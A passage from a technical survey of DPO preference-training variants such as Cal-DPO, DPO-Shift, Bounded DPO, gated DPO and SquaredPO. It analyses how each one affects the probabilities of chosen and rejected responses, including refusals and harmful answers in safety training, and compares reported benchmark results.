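The first part is a squared loss on the gap, with a target of 1/β. The second part, which IPO lacks, penalizes changes in the two log-probabilities that don't cancel each other out. If both log-probabilities fall by 10 nats, the gap stays the same but the second part rises from 0 to 200.

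The paper calls a model calibrated if each log-ratio equals the true reward divided by β. This definition omits the normalizer Z, which in the toy example reduced R's optimal log-ratio from 1 to 0.29. The targets of ±1/(2β) are therefore better understood as a practical choice than as the levels RLHF would reach. Like IPO's target, they are the same for every pair.

In the toy example, R cannot gain 5 nats, since raising its probability from 0.6 to 1 adds only 0.51. The Cal-DPO loss keeps pushing R's probability up and reaches its minimum at about 0.998 for R, 0.002 for H and zero for P. With long responses, both targets are easy to reach. A refusal could go from −80 nats to −75 and a harmful text from −70 to −75, and both would still be too unlikely to show up in samples. Every model that meets those two targets has the same loss, whatever other answers it gives.

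Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, proposed a constraint in place of targets. The method is also known as C2-DPO. It requires

φ(π(y_w)) + φ(π(y_l)) = φ(π_ref(y_w)) + φ(π_ref(y_l))

for some function φ that always increases or always decreases. The two probabilities can't then move in the same direction. A wider gap must mean that the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, which rules out the optimum where the chosen response keeps at most 37% of its reference probability.

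The choice of φ makes a large difference. If φ(t) = t, the constraint keeps R and H at a combined 0.9. Training can move all of that to R, but P stays at exactly 0.1. If φ is the logarithm, the constraint becomes a + b = 0, and R multiplied by H must stay at 0.18. Even with P at zero, R can reach at most 0.765, which leaves H at 0.235. An exact logarithmic constraint would therefore keep the harmful answer's probability from falling far whenever the refusal is already likely and has little room to rise. Asadi and colleagues avoid this hard limit by adding the deviation from the constraint to the loss as a penalty. They report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

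### A comparison of the three designs

*Cal-DPO* (2024) also includes a direct comparison. It uses Pythia-2.8B, trained on summaries of Reddit posts and on the HH-RLHF dialogues. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of the model before preference training and with the chosen responses, and the first two columns average these win rates. The third column shows the reward that a sentiment classifier gave to film reviews written by GPT-2 Large.

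| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% | 0.617 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 62.3% | 60.3% | 0.627 |
| DPOP | 65.9% | 63.3% | 0.632 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% | 0.645 |

The SFT term lowered both win rates, and DPOP's results were mixed. Cal-DPO did best throughout, though the comparison comes from its own developers. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model scored 28.1% on the GSM8K maths benchmark before training with either method, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. None of these tests measured refusals.

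### A protected response and unprotected skills

A more recent experiment shows that the protection can be narrow. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B using DPO with an added SFT term, which the paper describes as a common practical choice. The DPO loss used the average log-probability per token instead of the total, with β = 0.5, and the SFT term had a coefficient of 0.5. Most of the 549 training pairs contrasted a long analysis of a company's financial filing with a shortened version that lacked its figures and dates. The rest contrasted correct and incorrect tool calls.

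Yuan chose the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with eight random seeds, six of them new. Each model answered 160 questions on each of three tasks: extracting fields from a filing, writing a tool call, and sorting a query into one of five categories. The last column shows the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in nats per token |
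|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The chosen responses in the training data ended almost exactly at their reference probability, while the rejected ones lost about 14 nats per token. That drop accounts for at least 96% of the margin. The SFT term appears to have protected the texts it covered, but correct answers to the sorting task, which no pair covered, lost probability. The extraction task also had no pairs of its own but was hardly affected, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain the damage to sorting. Yuan suggests that sorting was affected most because its one-label answers differ most from the long chosen analyses, but three tasks are too few to test this.

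The damage also began early. Sorting accuracy had dropped by 8.6 points after 20 steps, when the margin was 0.75, and average accuracy was lowest, at 58.7%, near a margin of 3. At that point, a fifth of the outputs were not valid categories, and many of these were invented labels in the right style. The share of invalid outputs later halved, but outputs that named a valid but wrong category became more common. The margins depend on numerical precision. The final margin was about 7 on the compressed model used in training, but only about 3 when Yuan loaded the same adapters onto the uncompressed model.

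Yuan did not run the same training without the SFT term, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it. The second possibility is worth testing because, going by the coefficients, the SFT push on the chosen responses was twice DPO's at the start, about 4 times at a margin of 1 and 21 times at a margin of 3. When the damage was greatest, most of the upward push on long analytical answers came from the SFT term, which was meant to preserve them. The study also updated only 0.034% of the model's parameters and included no refusals, so a developer could not use it to choose an SFT coefficient for safety training.

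## Does limiting the push on the rejected response, or changing the penalty, help?

An SFT term strengthens the upward push on the chosen response. Other methods weaken the downward push on the rejected response, because that push also lowers the chosen response's probability when the two share parameters. Another approach replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which changes the loss for both responses. All these methods aim to keep the chosen response more probable, but they can also leave the rejected response more probable, which is dangerous in safety training because the rejected response is the harmful one.

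### Three ways to weaken the rejected side

As before, let a = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] and b = log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)], so that DPO's margin is β · (a − b).

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scales down the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor k between 0 and 1, so the loss becomes −log σ(β · (a − k · b)). The factor is either fixed, raised linearly from a minimum to 1 during training, or lowered linearly from 1 to that minimum.

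Bounded DPO, which *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces π(y_l) in the margin with the mixture λ · π(y_l) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l). If t = π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l), the loss becomes

−log σ(β · [a − log(λt + 1 − λ)]).

Setting λ = 1 gives DPO, and λ = 0 removes the rejected response from the loss. At the recommended λ = 0.5, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the gap.

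*Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies b by a gate g that depends on how probable the rejected response's tokens currently are. The loss is −log σ(β · (a − g · b)), with g = σ(50 · (p − p₀)). In the sequence version, p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and p₀ is 0.10. In the token version, p is their 10th percentile and p₀ is 0.005. Training treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. Since p can't be negative, g can't fall below about 0.007 in the sequence version or 0.438 in the token version.

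All three losses have a gradient of the same form,

∇loss = −β · σ(−m′) · [∇log π(y_w) − k · ∇log π(y_l)],

where m′ is the modified margin. The multiplier k is constant in DPO-Shift, equals g in the gated loss, and equals λt/(λt + 1 − λ) in Bounded DPO, where it starts at λ and shrinks with t. The table returns to the example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), where plain DPO made both responses less likely.

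| Multiplier k | Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −1.75 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.0067 (closed sequence gate) | +0.99 | +1.97 | −0.98 |

At k = 0.5, the step has the same direction as the earlier step with an SFT coefficient of 0.05, because in both the coefficient on the chosen gradient is twice the one on the rejected gradient. For a single pair, weakening the push on the rejected response differs from strengthening the push on the chosen one only in the size of the step. Below k = 0.4, the rejected response becomes more likely in this example, even though its own term still pushes its probability down.

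### How much push remains

The next table shows the size of the push on log π(y_l) as the rejected response becomes less probable, while the chosen response stays at its reference probability. The settings are β = 0.1, k = 0.75 for DPO-Shift, and λ = 0.5 for Bounded DPO. Both gates are at their lowest setting, as they would be for text with very improbable tokens.

| π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) | DPO | DPO-Shift | Bounded DPO | Sequence gate | Token gate |
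|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.00033 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.00048 | 0.00033 | 0.020 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.020 | 0.020 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00033 | 0.015 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00099 | 0.0023 | 4.8 × 10⁻²² | 0.00033 | 0.0051 |

Every push eventually goes to zero, but at very different rates. DPO's push shrinks in proportion to t^β, and DPO-Shift's shrinks more slowly, in proportion to t^(kβ). DPO-Shift's push starts weaker than DPO's but ends stronger, because scaling down the reward also delays the fall of the example weight. The token gate does the same. Bounded DPO's push shrinks in proportion to t, so it is almost gone by the time the rejected response has lost 99% of its probability.

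### DPO-Shift: a small change with a small effect

Yang and colleagues compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same model. The difference in log π(y_w) is proportional to (1 − k) · (g_w · g_l), so weakening the push on the rejected response makes the chosen response more likely than DPO would when the inner product g_w · g_l is positive. The formula treats the example weights of the two losses as equal, which is exact only at the start of training. On the UltraFeedback test set, with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, the weaker push makes the chosen response less likely than DPO would. By the same analysis, the model usually orders fewer pairs correctly when k is smaller, so Yang and colleagues recommend a value close to 1.

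UltraFeedback also contains pairs whose responses hardly differ. In one example, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." When the two responses are identical, DPO's gradient is zero. DPO-Shift's is (1 − k) times the gradient that raises the likelihood of the shared text, so it acts as a weak SFT term. This would help with the pairs of similar refusals that dominated the SORRY-Bench experiment. But if a pair consists of two similar harmful answers, DPO-Shift makes both more likely.

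Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift caused less displacement than DPO with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, and did better on MT-Bench and in a win-rate comparison. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found much less benefit on Pythia-410M. Under DPO-Shift, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 10.60 nats and that of rejected responses by 25.40. Under DPO, the drops were 11.90 and 26.35 nats.

### Bounded DPO: a floor under the chosen response

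For a single pair, Bounded DPO guarantees that if training lowers the loss from its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half at λ = 0.5. This is because the margin starts at 0, so a lower loss requires a positive margin, which means that a > log(λt + 1 − λ) ≥ log(1 − λ).

In the toy example at β = 0.1, model B has a Bounded DPO loss of 0.702, above the starting value of 0.693, so training that steadily lowers the loss can't reach it. The loss is also lower for model C (0.640) than for model D (0.878). But the guaranteed minimum for R is fairly low. A model with R at 0.35, H at 0.01 and P at 0.64 has a loss of 0.687, so the refusal rate could still fall from 60% to 35% while the loss improves. With many pairs, the average loss can also fall while the loss for one pair rises, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to that pair.

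The bound also keeps the example weight from shrinking toward zero. While the chosen response is at its reference level, the margin can't exceed 0.069, so the weight stays above 0.48 however rare the rejected response becomes. Bounded DPO then behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response with a coefficient of about β/2. For one pair, its optimum gives the chosen response a probability of 1, the same drawback the SFT term had for the pair of summaries.

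*Rethinking DPO* tested the method on IFEval, which has 541 instructions, and on school maths problems.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO scored highest each time, but each figure comes from a single training run, and gaps of one or two points could easily be noise. A separate 100-epoch experiment on 1% of UltraFeedback is more informative about the mechanism. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, while Bounded DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered it for the rejected ones. Bounded DPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO with an SFT term.

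### Gating the push

*Gradient-Gated DPO* builds on the squeezing account, in which pushing down an already improbable response mainly moves probability to the model's most likely tokens. Its gate therefore keeps the full push while the rejected response is fairly probable and weakens it once the response becomes improbable. The table shows average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M trained on HH-RLHF. The last column covers responses unrelated to the pair.

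| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Sequence gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Token gate | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

The chosen responses became much less likely under DPO but slightly more likely with either gate. With gating, their likelihood rose in all eight combinations of four models and two data sets. Part of the effect comes from the coefficient on the chosen response, β · σ(−m), shrinking more slowly. Early in the Pythia run, it fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with either gate.

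IPO removed most of the displacement even without a gate. If the drop in the chosen response's log-probability had grown in proportion to the gap, it would have been about 7 nats at IPO's gap of 8.48, but the measured drop was under 1 nat. Either most of the drop under DPO happened late in training, or IPO's different weighting of the pairs helped.

The gate's usefulness depends on where the rejected responses come from. A model usually assigns fairly high probability to the tokens in a response it wrote. If a 100-token response has a geometric mean token probability of 0.6, its log-probability has to fall by 179 nats before the sequence gate is half closed. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the models had written both responses in every pair, so this gate would probably have stayed open for most of the run and done little to prevent the drop in refusals. A harmful text by a human or another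 model may contain many improbable tokens, so the gate would weaken the push from the first step.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* described a similar gate in 2025, based on the average log-probability per token. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so this gate can close completely. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the method scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The method also included a modified supervised stage and sampled most of its rejected responses from the model during training, so the gate may explain only part of the gain.

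### Replacing the KL penalty

The penalty in the RLHF objective can be written as β times a sum over responses of π_ref(y) · F(t), where t = π(y)/π_ref(y). The KL divergence has F(t) = t · log t. At the optimum, moving a little probability between two responses gains nothing, so r(y) − β · F′(t) has the same value for both. The reward difference is therefore β · [F′(t_w) − F′(t_l)], and the loss becomes

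−log σ(β · [F′(t_w) − F′(t_l)]).

For the KL divergence, F′(t) is log t plus a constant that cancels, which gives DPO.

χPO, a method that Audrey Huang and colleagues published in 2025, adds ½(t − 1)² to the KL term, so F′(t) = t + log t. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, with F(t) = ½(log t)² and F′(t) = (log t)/t. They chose this function because its lowest point is at t = 1. The lowest points for the KL divergence and χPO are at 0.37 and 0.57, and their lemma on the altered objective links a lowest point below 1 to displacement at the optimum.

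The two replacements, χPO and SquaredPO, act on different sides of the pair. The push on a response's log-probability is the derivative of F′(t) with respect to log t, multiplied by β and the example weight. This derivative is 1 for DPO, 1 + t for χPO and (1 − log t)/t for SquaredPO. When a rejected response is rare, χPO's factor is close to 1, so χPO suppresses it much as DPO does. χPO differs from DPO mainly when a chosen response rises. At β = 0.01, a gain of 6.9 nats brings χPO's margin to about 10, whereas DPO would need a gap of 1,000 nats to reach the same margin.

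SquaredPO's factor grows quickly as a response's probability falls, reaching 33 at a tenth of the reference probability. The factor becomes negative once t exceeds e, so the loss stops pushing the chosen response up when its log-probability is 1 nat above the reference, and pushes it back down if it rises further.

A lowest point at t = 1 doesn't rule out displacement. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their condition necessary but not sufficient. In the toy example with β = 0.01, for instance, SquaredPO gives a margin of 0.017 to model A, which refuses 80% of the time, and 0.078 to model B, which refuses 30% of the time. Model B has the lower loss because it produces H less often.

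### Four epochs of summaries

Pipano and colleagues also ran their Reddit summarization experiment with SquaredPO and χPO, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs with β = 0.01. The table gives the win rates against the starting model on 512 new posts.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

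Unlike SquaredPO, DPO got much worse with further training. But SquaredPO barely improved on the starting model, which would itself score 50%. DPO after one epoch has the highest score in the table, though the differences in that row are within the margin of error. Stopping DPO after one epoch would therefore have scored as well as any other run in the table. On AlpacaEval 2, the three one-epoch models scored 29.2–29.6% after a correction for length.

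The researchers also tracked individual chosen responses. Of those that became less likely in the first epoch under DPO, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three epochs. Under SquaredPO, the share was 4.21%. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. These percentages don't measure how much probability the responses lost, and they exclude any response that rose slightly in one epoch, even if it did not recover its earlier loss. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

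Pipano and colleagues explain the result by the growing factor on the chosen response, which pulls it back harder the further it falls. But the factor on the rejected response also grows, and grows more if that response has fallen further. In model B, the factor is 3.4 for R and 14.6 for H, so the downward push outweighs the upward one by more than under DPO. Much of the improvement more likely comes from SquaredPO stopping early. Once the rejected response has lost about 5 nats, the example weight is almost zero and the pair stops lowering its own chosen response. The growing factor matters afterwards, if training on other pairs lowers the chosen response and shrinks the margin, which gives the pair weight again.

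The win rates come from only one model and one data set. All runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the full set of weights. The runs also used standard DPO settings, with no tuning for SquaredPO.

### What the protection costs

Suppose the chosen response stays at its reference probability and β = 0.01, as in that experiment. SquaredPO's margin is then −β · (log t)/t, where t refers to the rejected response. The figures below are calculated from the loss functions, not measured.

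| π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) | SquaredPO margin | SquaredPO push on log π(y_l) | DPO push on log π(y_l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.146 | 0.0049 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.0049 |
| 0.005 | 10.6 | 0.0003 | 0.0049 |
| 0.001 | 69 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.0048 |

SquaredPO first pushes the rejected response down much harder than DPO, then almost stops. Its margin reaches 10 when that response has fallen to about 0.5% of its reference probability. At the same point, DPO's example weight is 0.487, so it has hardly fallen. In the toy example, H's probability would stay at about 0.0016, which is about 1.6 million copies in a billion answers.

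A smaller β lowers this floor, but for the margin to reach 10 only when the rejected response is at a millionth of its reference probability, β would have to be about 7 × 10⁻⁷, far smaller than any usual setting. So a developer can't reuse a β value from DPO and expect similar suppression.

Measurements in *Gradient-Gated DPO* show the same trade-off in trained models. On Pythia-410M, the sequence gate left rejected responses 19 nats more probable than DPO did, or about 190 million times as probable. Relative to the chosen response, they were about 390 times as probable as under DPO. On LLaMA-7B, the token gate with extra supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised rejected responses 2.17 nats above the reference level, making them nearly nine times as probable. The paper attributes this to overlap between the two gradients. When the gate is nearly closed, the push that raises the chosen response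 also raises the rejected one, as in the last row of the table of multipliers.

For a long harmful text, how far the suppression spreads to other responses matters more than the probability of the exact wording. *Gradient-Gated DPO* treats a smaller drop in the probability of unrelated responses as a sign of healthier training, which is reasonable for general chat. In refusal training, however, the responses outside the pair include other harmful answers such as P, and a developer would want their probability to fall too.

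Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about this spread in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They collected the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then measured whether each half of DPO's gradient moved the model towards or away from those answers at earlier checkpoints. With Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the upward push when the prompts were like those in training. On prompts from a different data set, the upward push contributed more early on, but later the downward push moved the model towards its final answers and the upward push moved it away. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change. Bounded DPO, the gates and SquaredPO all weaken the downward push once the rejected response has become rare, which may be when that push shapes behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. However,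 the prompts tested helpfulness, and moving towards the final answers isn't necessarily an improvement.

None of the reported evaluations of these losses shows whether the extra probability produces more harmful answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* leaves the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. *Rethinking DPO* tested instruction following and maths, and Pipano and colleagues tested summaries and chat. Yang and colleagues base their claim of better performance on MT-Bench and a general win rate. A loss that protects the chosen refusal could raise or lower the overall rate of harmful answers, and only sampling answers to new dangerous requests would show which.

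### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

The gains in general quality are also uncertain. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that judges preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But the comparisons reused the same 30 prompts, so they are far from independent.

Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here. Without it, 20 independent tests of variants that are no better than DPO would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. But the correction also makes small improvements hard to detect. At the stricter threshold, a study needs about 1,500 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 9,300 for a win rate of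 52%.

Yuan reports Li's result in one sentence, without naming the variants, models, tests or sample sizes. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 20 variants included Bounded DPO, the gates or SquaredPO, or whether the study was large enough to detect gains of a few points. Failing to find a winner also doesn't show that the variants are equivalent to DPO. That would require an equivalence test.
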